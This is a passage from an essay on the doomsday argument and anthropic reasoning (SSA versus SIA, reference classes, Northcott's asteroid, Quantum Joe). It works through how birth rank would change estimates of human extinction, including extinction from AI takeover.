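A 50% prior on slow decline to extinction is probably too high. Spears claims that population will probably shrink, which is weaker than claiming that it will keep shrinking until nobody is left. If population fell to one billion and stayed there for 100,000 years, with people living to 80, there would be 1.25 trillion more births. That is a fairly large future, so the update would make it less likely. Birth rates could also recover, and the Navarra review notes that the authors' totals are not fixed. Still, 5% looks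 low for anyone who takes the recent projections seriously, and each percentage point added to the prior on slow decline reduces how much the update raises the probability of extinction from AI. Slow decline isn't what people mean by p(doom), though it would also be a very bad outcome, since it too would prevent nearly all the future lives in the long scenario.

### What if the machines count?

The example assumed that an AI takeover leaves nobody to count. Many people who worry about AI instead expect machines to replace us and build their own civilisation. If those machines are observers in our reference class, they count towards the total.

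This reverses the result. Suppose every AI takeover in the example leads to a machine population that brings the total number of observers to 100 trillion. AI's prior of 10% is then divided by 100 trillion instead of 120 billion, and the update lowers the probability of an AI takeover to about 0.2%. Other catastrophes rise to 57% and slow decline to 41%, so the argument would shift the main concern from AI to pandemics and birth rates. If instead half of the AI takeovers leave a vast machine population and half leave nothing, the total probability of a takeover rises to 51%, nearly all of it from the half that leaves nothing.

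The number of machines matters as well as their status. An AI takeover might leave billions of separate minds or only one. Turchin suggests that human minds might merge into a single superintelligent AI, which would keep the number of observers small. If the successor counts as one observer, the total stays close to 120 billion and the figure for AI returns to 67%. Nobody knows how to count minds that can copy and merge themselves, so the answer could depend on which counting convention we choose.

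Philosophers disagree about whether the reference class should include machines. Simpson includes all future observers on Earth, whether or not they are *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom considers that our descendants might become "posthumans" outside the reference class. In that case, the argument would show only that this transition will probably happen before vastly more humans have lived than have lived so far. Turchin says more generally that the argument predicts the end of whatever class you choose, but not how it ends. Humans could be massacred or could willingly become something else, and birth rank is not evidence for one over the other.

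Leslie would let someone who fears for humans leave machines out of the reference class. But a person can be interested in both humans and machines, and the two reference classes give different probabilities for the same event, so that person can't believe both. If every AI takeover would in fact lead to a vast machine population, the chance of such a takeover within a decade is 67% with machines left out and 0.2% with them included.

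Bostrom raises the same objection with a less dramatic example. In it, you are convinced that humans will die out at exactly the same time as the people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA, and you start with a 25% probability that this will happen before 2100. You belong to both groups but have a different position in each, so the answer you get about the same date depends on which group you use. Leslie had suggested that adjusting the prior could remove such conflicts. Bostrom points out that what you know about the dangers already fixes the prior, and that the two groups would give different answers whatever the prior was.

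Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, gives this dependence on the reference class as the main reason to think the doomsday argument absurd. Neal argues that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, but the choice of a reference class expresses at most an ethical judgement, which shouldn't change anyone's beliefs about the facts. Deciding that machines deserve to count as people may be a good reason to treat them well, but it is hard to see how that decision could make them 300 times less likely to replace us.

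## Deciding whether birth rank is evidence at all

The updates so far all use SSA without SIA, the rule that counts your existence as evidence for a larger population. Accepting SIA as well cancels the update, so a p(doom) of 10% stays at 10%. Whether to accept SIA therefore matters more than the birth totals or the number of competing hazards.

### How SIA cancels the update

Suppose again that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, and that your hazard-based estimate gives the smaller total a probability of 10%. SIA and your birth rank each change the odds by a factor of 1,000, in opposite directions, so the probability stays at 10%.

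| Step | Odds of the short future to the long one | Probability of the short future |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard-based estimate | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| You take account of existing at all | 1 to 9,000 | 0.01% |
| You take account of your birth rank | 1 to 9 | 10% |

The philosopher Dennis Dieks was the first to discuss this cancellation. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, the physicist Olum (2000) derived it for the same two totals and concluded that the chance of disaster is whatever you would ordinarily estimate.

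SIA cancels the birth-rank update for any number of futures, because SIA multiplies each future's prior by its number of births and the update divides by the same number. In the four-future example, the probability of AI extinction returns from 67% to 10%. The choice of reference class also stops mattering, because the size of the class is multiplied in and then divided out. Neal shows that this holds for any class broad enough to include everybody who could have had your evidence, so a person who accepts SIA need not decide whether to include machines.

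Birth rank is still strong evidence for someone who accepts SIA. Before learning their birth rank, that person would be nearly certain of a long future, as the middle row of the table shows. Learning that only about 117 billion people came before them makes a long future much less likely. Hazard-based estimates leave out both the initial shift toward a long future and the shift back, but the two cancel, so the estimates are still right.

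### Were you bound to exist?

Leslie, Bostrom and Olum all discuss a case in which God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and on tails he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie starts at 50% for heads and moves to 99% for heads, because your room number is a hundred times more probable on heads. Olum starts at 99% for tails, because tails produces a hundred times as many people who could be you, and then returns to 50% after taking the room number into account.

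Olum compares the case to two laboratory experiments on which he thinks everyone should agree. In both, the experimenter tosses a coin and fills ten rooms if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. In the first experiment, she recruits subjects at random from a huge pool that includes you. Being recruited is then good evidence for tails, and a low room number only cancels that evidence. In the second, she has guaranteed you a place whichever way the coin lands, so being recruited is no evidence either way, and a low room number makes heads 99% likely. The doomsday argument works only if your existence is like the guaranteed place. Olum thinks it can't be, because everybody in the rooms should be able to reason the same way, and there are only ten places to guarantee if the coin lands heads.

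A defender of Leslie can answer that there is no pool of possible people waiting to be born. Neal has an example that doesn't need such a pool. A sailor has a lover in each of two ports and tosses a coin to decide how many children to have. He has a child with each woman if it lands tails, and one child if it lands heads, with the woman whose port comes first in a certain guidebook. You are his child, and you haven't seen the guidebook. Your mother was certain to have his child on tails and had an even chance on heads, so tails is twice as likely as heads, and the chance that you have a half-sibling is two thirds. Then you find the guidebook, and your port is listed first. You would have been born however the coin landed, so the chance of a half-sibling falls to one half.

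Finding the guidebook corresponds to learning your birth rank. Neal adds that if you doubt the reasoning, you can ask your mother, who existed before the toss and would give the same answers. This seems to me the best argument for SIA, because it doesn't depend on people who never existed.

SSA without SIA also has strange results. In an example that Olum takes from Bostrom, a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would damage the Earth without killing everyone. Humanity firmly commits to colonising space if, and only if, the star explodes. If colonisation would multiply the number of people who ever live by a thousand, our early birth rank cuts the chance of an explosion from 90% to about 0.9%. This holds even if the star exploded years ago and the light hasn't reached us yet. Olum calls this kind of influence ridiculous and treats it as grounds for rejecting the reasoning behind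 it.

### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a case called the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists have two theories left, one implying a trillion trillion observers in the cosmos and the other a trillion times as many. The evidence favours neither, and a cheap experiment will soon decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells the physicists not to run it, because SIA already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times more likely.

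The result would hardly change her mind, either. If the experiment favoured the smaller universe and misled only one time in a billion, her odds on the larger universe would still be a thousand to one, down from a trillion to one.

Olum is willing to say that the philosopher is right, but he also suggests that a theory might deserve a lower starting probability in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes. SIA would then only cancel this penalty, and we would judge the theories on their merits. Olum offers this for cosmology, but applying it to human futures would revive the doomsday argument. If long futures also started with a penalty in proportion to their size, SIA would only cancel that penalty, and birth rank would raise the probability of early extinction by the full factor of 1,000.

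SSA has a presumptuous philosopher problem too. Suppose two theories make the same predictions about everyone born so far, but one implies a trillion times as many people in total. A philosopher who knows her birth rank and accepts SSA without SIA would conclude, by the same reasoning as the doomsday argument, that the theory with fewer people is nearly certain. She would also tell the physicists to cancel their experiment. The presumptuous philosopher is therefore a real problem for SIA, but hardly a reason to prefer SSA without it.

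### What "I am here now" already contains

Mogensen tries to keep the cancellation while avoiding the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion. In *Doomsday rings twice* he starts from a reply by Bradley Monton. The presumptuous philosopher doesn't know her birth rank, but she knows that she is here now, at a place and time that exactly one person occupies whichever theory is true. If she is a random draw from all observers, the chance of being that person is a trillion times greater in the smaller universe. This cancels the advantage that SIA gave the larger one, so she should let the experiment go ahead.

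The reply creates a new problem, because you also know that you are here now, and this knowledge has already cancelled the effect of SIA for you too. If you then learn your birth rank, nothing seems to be left to cancel the update towards early extinction.

Mogensen's solution is *screening off*, in which one piece of evidence makes another irrelevant because it already contains the relevant information. In his example, a witness named Madhav reports that a mugger wore a blue jumper. It follows that Madhav gave at least one of two descriptions, a mugger in a blue jumper or a mugger who was a green elephant. Learning only this either-or statement would give you some evidence for the jumper, but it adds nothing once you know the actual report. Similarly, if somebody occupies your place and time on both hypotheses, you must have been born before anyone who exists only if humanity has a long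 future. Birth rank was evidence for a short future only because it showed this. The likelihood ratio is 1,000 whether your exact rank is 60 billion or 117 billion, so learning the rank changes nothing.

The logic is sound, but it doesn't remove the update for someone who rejects SIA. Start with Mogensen's prior of 5% for the short future:

- With SIA, the odds go from 1 to 19 to 1 to 19,000. "I am here now" brings them back to 1 to 19, and birth rank leaves them there, at 5%.
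- Without SIA, "I am here now" takes the odds from 1 to 19 straight to 1,000 to 19, and birth rank leaves them there, at 98%.

So screening off shows that birth rank and location are a single piece of evidence, which can't be counted twice. SIA is still needed to cancel it. Darren Bradley, a philosopher who defends the doomsday argument, had already pointed out that anyone who knows such a location also knows the relevant facts about birth rank. Mogensen calls this a Pyrrhic victory for the argument, but that is true only for people who accept SIA. He does not think anthropic reasoning is harmless in general, and he builds a separate argument, based on our importance, that is not screened off.

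### Does a birth rank only rule out smaller totals?

Neal rejects both assumptions and proposes *full non-indexical conditioning*. Under this rule, you ask how probable each hypothesis makes it that somebody with exactly your knowledge and memories exists, ignoring the fact that this person is you. The chance that the 60 billionth human has all your memories is tiny, but it is the same whether 40 billion or 100 trillion more people follow. A known birth rank therefore rules out totals smaller than itself but does not change the relative odds of the others.

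If someone thinks 100 billion and 100 trillion are equally likely totals for the number of humans who will ever live, Neal's rule leaves the probability of the larger total at 50%, whereas SSA cuts it to 0.1%. A p(doom) for the coming decades already takes everyone born so far as given, so it leaves out the same totals that Neal's rule excludes.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, agree with Neal that you should use all your memories, but think he leaves out a step. For a reasoner called Alice, they multiply the probability that she exists by the probability that she is the one selected from all existing observers. If there are *N* observers in total and Alice's rank is *k*, the product is a constant times 1/*N* when *N* is at least *k*, and zero otherwise. Neal's rule has the cut-off at *k* but not the factor of 1/*N*. Including that factor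 restores the full doomsday update.

A common complaint about treating your birth rank as a random draw from all humans is that no draw took place. *The Meta-Anthropic Argument*, a forum post whose author has seen people cite the doomsday argument as grounds for a high p(doom), objects that nobody can draw a random sample from all humans until the last one has died. Brewer and colleagues give a good answer using the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors. You give each door a probability of one third because you don't know where the prize is, even if you don't believe anyone placed it at random. The forum post has a better objection: people wonder about their place in history mostly while they know little about the future. If only early people ask the question, then someone who is asking it shouldn't be surprised to be early. But this amounts to choosing a narrow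 reference class, the people who ask the question.

Brewer and colleagues justify the selection step with an example. Alice has been locked in a cell all her life and has no idea how common life is, so her prior is spread evenly over many orders of magnitude. Under Neal's rule, which omits the selection step, merely existing makes her 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets. This is the same problem as in the presumptuous philosopher case. With the selection step, Alice learns only that the universe probably produces at least one observer.

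Brewer and colleagues also accept a consequence that Neal finds absurd. Suppose an asteroid is about to kill everyone, and you will be the last to die because you are alone on South Georgia, on the far side of the world from the impact. By doomsday reasoning, you should suspect that few people ever lived and that the historical records are fake. Brewer and colleagues reply that the inference is correct but weak, since a survivor would have a great deal of evidence about the past, and a "relatively modest" factor of 1/*N* would not shift their beliefs far. That may be true of the past, but we have no comparable evidence about how many people will live in the future, and the same factor favors a total of 200 billion people over 200 trillion by 1,000 to 1.

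Their paper also claims that the choice of reference class doesn't affect substantive conclusions, provided the class is large enough for the question. This doesn't settle whether to count machines. In the four-future example, the probability of an AI takeover is still either 67% or 0.2%, depending on whether the class includes machines, and someone has to decide which class is large enough.

### Simpson's attempt to get round SIA

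Simpson claims that the doomsday argument survives even if we accept SIA, and that this version implies the annual extinction risk of about 0.2% described earlier. If so, the choice between the rules would not matter.

Simpson's reasoning uses urns in place of civilisations. Each urn holds balls numbered from 1 upwards, and some urns hold far more than others. Suppose someone mixes the balls from all the urns and draws number 20. If there are a million balls, they could have come from 40,000 urns of 25 balls or from ten urns of 100,000. The first case has 40,000 balls numbered 20 and the second has only ten, so the draw favours small urns by 4,000 to 1. SIA favours a larger total number of balls, but a large total can come from many small urns just as well as from a few large ones. Simpson concludes that SIA gives no support to large civilisations, and that our low birth rank still counts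 against them.

Simpson's argument is weak where it holds the total number of people fixed while changing the size of each civilisation. Suppose one universe has 1,000 civilisations of 200 billion people each, and another has 1,000 civilisations of 200 trillion each. Both contain 1,000 people with your birth rank, so SIA combined with your rank favours neither. To get Simpson's result, you have to compare the 1,000 small civilisations with a single large one. Our having a long future would then have to mean that 999 other civilisations never existed. That could happen if old civilisations spread and stopped new ones from arising, but Simpson relies only on the remark that a given total is as likely to come from many small groups as from one large one. Neal considers the case of many intelligent species and finds that SIA cancels the update there too, because only the number of species that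 reach your birth rank matters, not how long they last afterwards.

Simpson concedes that, in the standard calculation with SIA, birth rank only rules out the totals below it. He replies that this drives the doomsday argument, because it removes most of any broad prior. That is right for someone who starts with no idea whether a civilisation contains thousands of people or quadrillions, but a person with a p(doom) has already ruled out those totals.

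The 0.2% figure has little to do with danger. It is roughly Simpson's figure for births per year divided by the number of births so far. That ratio is 0.14%, or about 0.17% after averaging over the uncertainty in past births. It might serve as a starting point for someone who knows nothing about the hazards, but it is no reason to raise an estimate that already takes them into account.

### Counting supporters and critics

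Philosophers and physicists have argued about these rules for decades without agreeing, so it is reasonable to be unsure whether the doomsday argument works. Turchin tries to quantify this uncertainty by treating researchers' published positions as bets. He lists 8 supporters and 11 critics, which gives the argument a probability of 8/19, or 0.42. Weighting the two sides by h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work, raises the probability to 0.74. He then splits the 0.74 between mild versions of the argument, on which extinction may be thousands or millions of years away, and strong versions, on which it comes within a few centuries. The strong versions get 0.49, which he reads as a roughly 50% chance of human extinction in the next few centuries.

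The draft contains two arithmetic errors. Turchin divides the sum of the critics' h-indices, 158, by 20, but there are 11 critics. Dividing by 11 lowers the weighted probability from 0.74 to 0.62. He also gives the mild group a third of the probability, which should be a quarter because he assigns it two of the eight supporters. The two errors nearly cancel, and correcting both puts the strong versions at 0.47.

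The list itself is a bigger problem. It counts Bostrom as a supporter, though Turchin describes Bostrom's position as uncertain. Olum appears among the critics, though he wrote papers on a "universal" doomsday argument with Alexander Vilenkin, who counts as a supporter because of that argument. Simpson is in the strong group despite forecasting only a 13% chance of extinction by 2100. Vilenkin's h-index of 66, the highest in the table, mostly reflects his standing in cosmology.

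The supporters do not even support the same argument. Katja Grace's version starts from the puzzle of why we see no aliens. Either civilisations like ours rarely arise, or many arise and nearly all die before they spread through space. SIA favours the second explanation, because it has more people in our position, and so Grace's argument predicts trouble ahead. But SIA is also the rule that cancels the Carter–Leslie argument. If Grace is right, Leslie is wrong, so adding their votes together makes no sense. (Grace's argument does mean that SIA may not leave p(doom) untouched once aliens come into the picture. The update then comes from the empty sky and not from birth rank.)

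Turchin's calculation also equates a 49% chance that the argument is valid with a 49% chance of extinction. It treats extinction as certain if a strong version is true and counts no risk if all versions are false. He says that the argument's failure would not guarantee survival, but the 50% estimate omits the ordinary dangers that would remain.

### Averaging the two answers

A sounder method is to work out p(doom) with the update and without it, then weight each answer by how likely you think it is that the argument works. If your credence in the argument is *c*, the four-future example gives

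*c* × 67% + (1 − *c*) × 10%.

A 5% credence in the argument gives a p(doom) of about 13%, and a 40% credence gives about 33%. Each additional ten percentage points of credence add 5.7 points to p(doom). With this method, the answer depends on the hazard-based estimate whatever your credence in the argument, unlike in Turchin's calculation.

The result depends on which other futures you consider and whether machines count as observers. The table shows the result under three answers from the previous section, for someone who fully accepts the argument and starts with a 10% probability of near-term extinction from AI.

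| Version of the example | If the argument works | With 5% credence | With 40% credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original four futures | 67% | 13% | 33% |
| Slow population decline given a 50% prior | 19% | 10% | 14% |
| Every AI takeover leaves 100 trillion machines, which count | 0.2% | 10% | 6% |

Someone with a 40% credence in the doomsday argument could reasonably end up with an extinction estimate anywhere between 6% and 33%. Someone unsure about the reference class also has to average over the possible classes.

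It is also hard to know what to base the credence on. There is no track record of doomsday arguments about whole species to check it against, and counting how many authors take each side is a poor substitute. Most people would base it on how convincing they found the examples with the rooms and the sailor.

*Solving the Doomsday argument*, another forum post, takes the view that the rival anthropic theories are correct answers to different questions, which would make the averaging pointless. Suppose God's coin toss happens separately in many worlds. Of all the people in the first ten rooms across those worlds, half live in worlds with only ten people. But if you pick one person at random from each world and keep only those in the first ten rooms, about 99% of them come from ten-person worlds. Both figures are right, and their average answers neither question. Someone who wants a p(doom) to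 plan by is probably asking how many people in our position face early extinction. Counting that way gives 50% in the coin toss and doesn't change the hazard-based estimate.

Even if you want to average the results of SSA and SIA, it isn't obvious that your credence in each should stay fixed. The two rules lead you to expect different birth ranks, so your actual rank might be evidence about which to trust. In the earlier example, the total number of people is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, with 10% on the smaller total. Under SIA, you are almost certain of the larger total before you learn your rank, and only one person in a thousand in that total is among the first 200 billion. Under SSA, you keep 10% on the smaller total, in which everyone is among the first 200 billion. Your rank is therefore about 91 times more probable under SSA. If you treat that as a likelihood ratio, a 5% credence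 in SSA becomes 83%, and the probability of the short future rises to 84%. Averaging with the credence fixed at 5% would have given 14%.

A defender of SIA would reject this calculation because it counts your birth rank, but not your existence, as evidence about the rules. SIA says you were far more likely to exist if there are more people. Others would say that a rule for reasoning isn't a hypothesis about the world, so a birth rank can't count for or against it. Simple averaging is justified only if one of these replies is right.

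## Whether evidence about the hazard overrides birth rank

Many people think that evidence about AI should override the doomsday argument. They may mean that the evidence can *outweigh* birth rank, so that a strong enough case for safety leaves extinction unlikely even after the update. Or they may mean that it *replaces* birth rank, so that anyone who has studied the danger should not change their p(doom) because of birth rank. Defenders of the argument can accept the first claim, which is ordinary Bayesian arithmetic, but the second is much stronger.

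### Outweighing a factor of 1,000

Bostrom wrote a FAQ on the doomsday argument from a believer's point of view, although he considers the argument inconclusive. In it he reminds readers that they "have to take account of standard empirical factors". Someone who thinks nuclear war, germ warfare and other dangers are extremely unlikely to end humanity can stay fairly confident of a long future, even after updating on the doomsday argument.

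He needs the word "extremely" because Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood ratio from birth rank by the likelihood ratio from any new evidence about the hazard. If birth rank favours a short future by 1,000 to 1, only evidence that favours a long future by 1,000 to 1 will cancel it. The table follows a person who starts at 10%, considers only a short and a long future, and then receives new evidence that AI is safe.

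| Strength of the new evidence for safety | Estimate without birth rank | Estimate with a birth-rank ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 99.1% |
| 10 to 1 | 1.1% | 91.7% |
| 100 to 1 | 0.11% | 52.6% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.011% | 10% |

A safety test would provide 1,000-to-1 evidence if safe systems always passed it and dangerous ones passed only once in a thousand attempts. Ten independent findings would also be enough if each were twice as probable if AI is safe, since doubling ten times gives 1,024. Ten results from the same method would not count as independent. With Leslie's factor of 12.7, four such findings would more than cancel the update.

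Birth rank still matters even in the last row of the table. The person ends up at 10%, but without birth rank the same evidence would have brought them down to about one in 9,000. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) describes the doomsday argument as applying "huge Bayes Factors" (likelihood ratios) against any long future, large enough to make the search for extraterrestrial intelligence look nearly futile. Evidence could in principle outweigh a factor that large, but nobody has evidence about AI that is nearly strong enough.

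### Northcott's asteroid

The philosopher Robert Northcott argues for replacement in *A dilemma for the Doomsday Argument* (2016). He imagines that astronomers discover a large asteroid that could hit Earth in a few days. They put the probability of a collision at 0.5 because they can't measure the asteroid's path more precisely. The science is well established, and no expert disputes the figure. A collision would certainly kill everyone, and nobody can prevent it.

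Northcott argues that the probability of Doom-Now, his term for extinction within days, is then 0.5 plus a tiny amount for other causes. Earlier estimates make almost no difference. Someone who gave immediate extinction a chance of one in a thousand last week and someone who gave it one in a million should both now say 0.5. The observation replaces the earlier estimate instead of adjusting it, which Northcott calls *trumping*. If a few more hours at the telescope raised the figure to 0.75, that would trump the 0.5 in turn.

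If defenders of the doomsday argument change the astronomers' estimate of 0.5, they are correcting astronomers about an asteroid's path based on their own birth rank. If they leave the estimate alone, the argument looks irrelevant, because it was interesting only for changing estimates based on evidence.

Northcott adds two variations that make the first choice harder to accept. In one, a second asteroid approaches Mars, also with a 0.5 chance of a collision. Hitting Mars would hardly affect the number of humans, so the argument changes the estimate for Earth but not for Mars, although the physical evidence is the same for both. In the other, someone has connected a doomsday device to a single quantum event with two possible results, Up and Down, each with a probability of 0.5. The device destroys the Earth only if the result is Up. Assigning Up any other probability contradicts well-confirmed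 physics, and Northcott calls that believing in miracles.

The Mars case is less damaging than it looks. If birth rank is evidence at all, we have one more piece of evidence about the asteroid heading for Earth than about its twin, so it isn't odd to give them different probabilities. The quantum device is harder to explain away. An asteroid already has a definite path, which we might learn about indirectly, but on the usual understanding of quantum chance, there is no hidden fact about the device that we could learn from birth rank.

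### Which way the estimate moves

Northcott thinks the doomsday argument lowers the probability of immediate doom. He grants that the number of humans born so far is the single most likely total, but the average of the possible totals is much higher. He concludes that the argument favours a future much longer than a few days.

A compromise between an estimate of 0.5 and a forecast made from birth rank alone, as in Gott's method, would be below 0.5. About 1.8 million people are born in five days, and the chance that we are among the last 1.8 million of at least 117 billion births is about 1 in 65,000.

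The Carter–Leslie version instead starts from the astronomers' 50% probability of a hit and multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio. On Northcott's own round figures, 60 billion people have been born so far, and the total will reach 10 trillion if humanity has a long future. If the asteroid hits, the total stays at 60 billion. The likelihood ratio in favour of a hit is therefore 10 trillion divided by 60 billion, or about 167, which raises the probability of a hit from 50% to about 99.4%.

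The result is less extreme if a miss leaves us with other dangers. Suppose that 117 billion people have been born and that a miss returns us to the four-future example, where AI, other catastrophes and slow decline are all still possible. Birth rank then raises the probability of a hit from 50% to about 87%. It can never lower that probability, because immediate extinction produces the smallest total still possible, and our birth rank is more probable the smaller the total is.

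This correction strengthens Northcott's main objection. Raising the astronomers' figure to 99.4% is much harder to accept than lowering it slightly. Under the argument, the Martian asteroid's chance of impact stays at 50% while its twin is almost certain to hit us, and anyone who trusts the argument should bet at 167 to 1 on the result of a fair quantum event.

The correction does weaken Northcott's claim that the only alternative is irrelevance. He considers a calculation that would let a defender of the doomsday argument agree with the astronomers. It combines a 0.5 chance of a hit, which makes Doom-Now certain, with a 0.5 chance of a miss, after which Doom-Now has the very low probability that the doomsday argument supposedly gives it. The total probability of Doom-Now is then just over 0.5. But this calculation takes the 0.5 chance of a collision as fixed, which is the point in dispute.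 And if it is fixed, birth rank can still affect what we expect after a miss, because the astronomers have told us nothing about that.

The same thing happens with AI. Suppose the evidence about AI is good enough to fix the probability of extinction from AI at 10%, while birth rank still applies to everything else. In the four-future example, other catastrophes would rise from 3% to 51% and slow decline from 5% to 37%, leaving less than 2% for a long future. Someone with excellent evidence about AI would therefore have to become much more worried about pandemics. So replacement is attractive only if evidence about every hazard replaces birth rank, even when that evidence is much poorer than what Northcott's astronomers have.

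### Why averaging is the wrong method

To work out which side of the dilemma a defender should choose, Northcott treats the astronomers and the doomsday argument as two sources that each estimate the probability of Doom-Now. Statisticians often combine independent estimates by inverse-variance weighting. Each estimate *y* has a standard deviation *σ*, which measures its uncertainty, and the combined estimate is

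(*y*₁/*σ*₁² + *y*₂/*σ*₂²) ÷ (1/*σ*₁² + 1/*σ*₂²).

Northcott assigns the astronomers an estimate of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.001, and the doomsday argument an estimate of 0.001. If the doomsday estimate's standard deviation is also 0.001, the two get equal weight and the combined figure is about 0.25. If it is 0.1, the astronomers get 10,000 times the weight and the combined figure is 0.49995, almost identical to their own estimate. Northcott thinks the larger uncertainty is more realistic because the argument depends on disputed choices, such as the reference class and the future birth rate.

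He doesn't recommend believing either result. He thinks the right answer is exactly 0.5 in both cases, and the calculations only show how far from 0.5 a defender would have to move.

Even for that purpose, the method doesn't suit the Carter–Leslie argument. Inverse-variance weighting is for combining measurements of the same thing that have different errors, such as two opinion polls. Birth rank isn't a second measurement of the asteroid's path, and Leslie's procedure would never produce the 0.001. A weighted average also has to lie between the two estimates, whereas two pieces of evidence together can justify a probability higher or lower than either would alone. If each of two independent witnesses would alone raise your confidence from 50% to 80%, together they should raise it to 94%. Northcott's numbers are also a problem, because a normal distribution centred on 0.001 with a standard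 deviation of 0.1 puts nearly half its weight on probabilities below zero.

The mistake affects Northcott's reading of Leslie. He cites a calculation in *The End of the World* that raises the risk of early doom from 1% to 50% or even 99%, and dismisses it because, he says, it assumes that the two estimates are equally uncertain. But Leslie was multiplying the odds from one estimate by a likelihood ratio, not averaging two estimates, so a vague 1% and a precise 1% give the same answer.

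### From the asteroid to vaguer dangers

Nobody's evidence about AI is as good as the astronomers' evidence about the asteroid, so Northcott needs to show that even poor evidence about a hazard overrides birth rank. He first supposes that scientists are less sure of the asteroid's chance of hitting us, but that their best estimate is still 0.5. He compares this to estimating how often a coin lands heads from 10 tosses instead of 100. Having fewer tosses makes you less certain, but gives you no reason to depart from the estimate they support. He then turns to humanity's real future, where the evidence is vaguer still, and argues that only the amount of uncertainty has changed. Anyone who would defer to the evidence about the asteroid but not to the evidence about the real dangers has to say how uncertain evidence must be before deferring to it stops being rational, and why.

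Defenders have a good answer to this, because the update can grow gradually with the uncertainty. As in the reconstruction of Carter's reasoning, apply the update to your beliefs about what fraction of species like ours die early, again with a ratio of 1,000. If your estimate of early extinction starts at 50%:

- If you are certain that the fraction is one half, you stay at 50%.
- If you think it is either 40% or 60%, you move to 52%.
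- If you think it is either 10% or 90%, you move to 82%.
- If you think it is either zero or 100%, you move to 99.9%.

Everyone on this list agrees that if the true chance is 40%, then the probability is 40%. They think birth rank changes only how plausible each possible value of the chance is. So a defender can concede the asteroid case, where the chance is known precisely, and still want to use birth rank to update a p(doom) that comes from a confused literature. Northcott's comparison with the coin fails for the same reason. Ten tosses and a hundred may support the same best estimate, but someone who has seen only ten should change that estimate more when new evidence arrives.

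Northcott leaves open one role for the doomsday argument. It might set your starting probabilities before you look at any evidence about the world, instead of correcting the result at the end. He accepts that Bayes' rule gives the same answer in either order, but he thinks this version avoids the objection, because evidence is supposed to revise starting beliefs and nobody is overruling a scientist. The asteroid observations would still override a starting belief of this kind, though vaguer evidence might not.

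Even then, Northcott suspects that little of birth rank's original influence would remain, because we have since learned a great deal that bears on how long humanity will last, from the frequency of supervolcanoes to the prospects for settling other planets. He admits that this would be hard to prove or disprove.

This has two problems. First, if updating at the end gives the same number as updating at the beginning, it is hard to see how believing that number can be irrational in one case and acceptable in the other. Second, a large quantity of evidence doesn't outweigh anything unless it strongly favours one outcome. After a million tosses of a fair coin, you will know very precisely that its chance of heads is one half, but you'll still have no idea how the next toss will land. To outweigh a factor of 1,000, our knowledge of volcanoes, wars and computers would have to favour long survival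 by much more than 1,000 to 1.

### Following the known chances

The quantum trigger is the strongest part of Northcott's case, and other philosophers have examined the principle behind it in more detail. An *objective chance* is a probability fixed by how the world works, such as that of a quantum event, rather than a degree of belief. Under David Lewis's Principal Principle, if you know the chance of something, your degree of belief in it should normally equal that chance. Lewis made an exception for inadmissible evidence, which is evidence about the outcome that the chance doesn't reflect. For example, if you have seen a fair coin land tails, you should no longer give heads a probability of 50%.

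Thomas (2021) uses a version of this principle in *Doomsday and Objective Chance* to block the doomsday argument. In his example, humanity has a 1/2 chance of dying out early, after 100 billion people, and a 1/2 chance of lasting until 100 quadrillion have lived. You know these chances, and you learn that you are the 70 billionth person. Under SSA, the likelihood ratio is a million, so you should be practically certain that humanity will die out early. Thomas says your credence in this should be 1/2.

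Thomas argues that a principle about how chances guide beliefs has to apply to people tossing coins, since those are the cases that make it plausible. Such people know who they are and roughly when they are living. He therefore says that chances guide your beliefs directly when your evidence picks out exactly one place for you in every world that might be actual. "I am the 70 billionth person" does this whether doom is early or late, assuming for simplicity, as he does, that everyone lives equally long. So a person who knows their birth rank is in the normal position of somebody watching a fair coin, and the known chance of 1/2 applies.

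If your credence in early doom should be 1/2 after you learn your birth rank, you must have favoured late doom by about a million to one before learning it. Thomas accepts this and derives a general rule, Proportionality, which in a case like this compares the expected numbers of people who could be you. Before you know your rank, early doom contributes half of 100 billion people and late doom contributes half of 100 quadrillion. Afterwards, each contributes half of one person. Thomas agrees that the initial confidence looks ridiculous, but he replies that someone with no idea who or when they are is in a ridiculous position, so we shouldn't expect their beliefs to look sensible.

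SIA gives the same numbers, but Thomas thinks its foundation is shaky. He doubts that anybody can seriously believe, as cosmology, that nature draws the people who will exist from a pool of possible people. He also sees nothing unreasonable in thinking that each of us can be certain of existing without any evidence, in which case we learn nothing from the fact that we exist. His own argument needs only the link between chance and belief.

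Thomas acknowledges a remaining difficulty: the universe may be so large that it contains near-perfect duplicates of you and your surroundings, in which case no evidence you could get would pick out a single place. Suppose the late-doom world consists of a million distant groups, each a copy of the 100 billion people who would have lived anyway. Thomas then has to be extremely confident of late doom, whatever the chances are, and he accepts this. For ordinary events such as a coin toss, his confidence can still match the chances, provided that the number of your duplicates doesn't depend on the result.

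### Quantum Joe

Bostrom accepts that birth rank and known chances can conflict, and takes the opposite side. In Bostrom (2001), *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, an amateur scientist called Joe discovers that he is the only observer who has existed so far. He builds a quantum device that outputs a digit from 0 to 9, each with a one-in-ten chance. A second machine will then create ten thousand clones of him unless the digit is 0, in which case that machine is destroyed and Joe will be the only observer there ever was.

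Joe knows from the physics that the digit has a 10% chance of being 0. But if he treats himself as a random draw from all observers, he is 10,001 times more likely to be first when there are no clones. That raises the odds of 0 from 1:9 to about 1,111:1, so by this reasoning he should be 99.9% sure that the digit is 0.

Bostrom replies that Joe's birth rank is inadmissible evidence, so the Principal Principle doesn't apply to him. Chances summarise facts about the world, but not which person in it you are. Joe has that extra information, so his beliefs may depart from the chances without contradicting them. On this account birth rank overrides the chance, contrary to Northcott's view that evidence about a hazard overrides birth rank.

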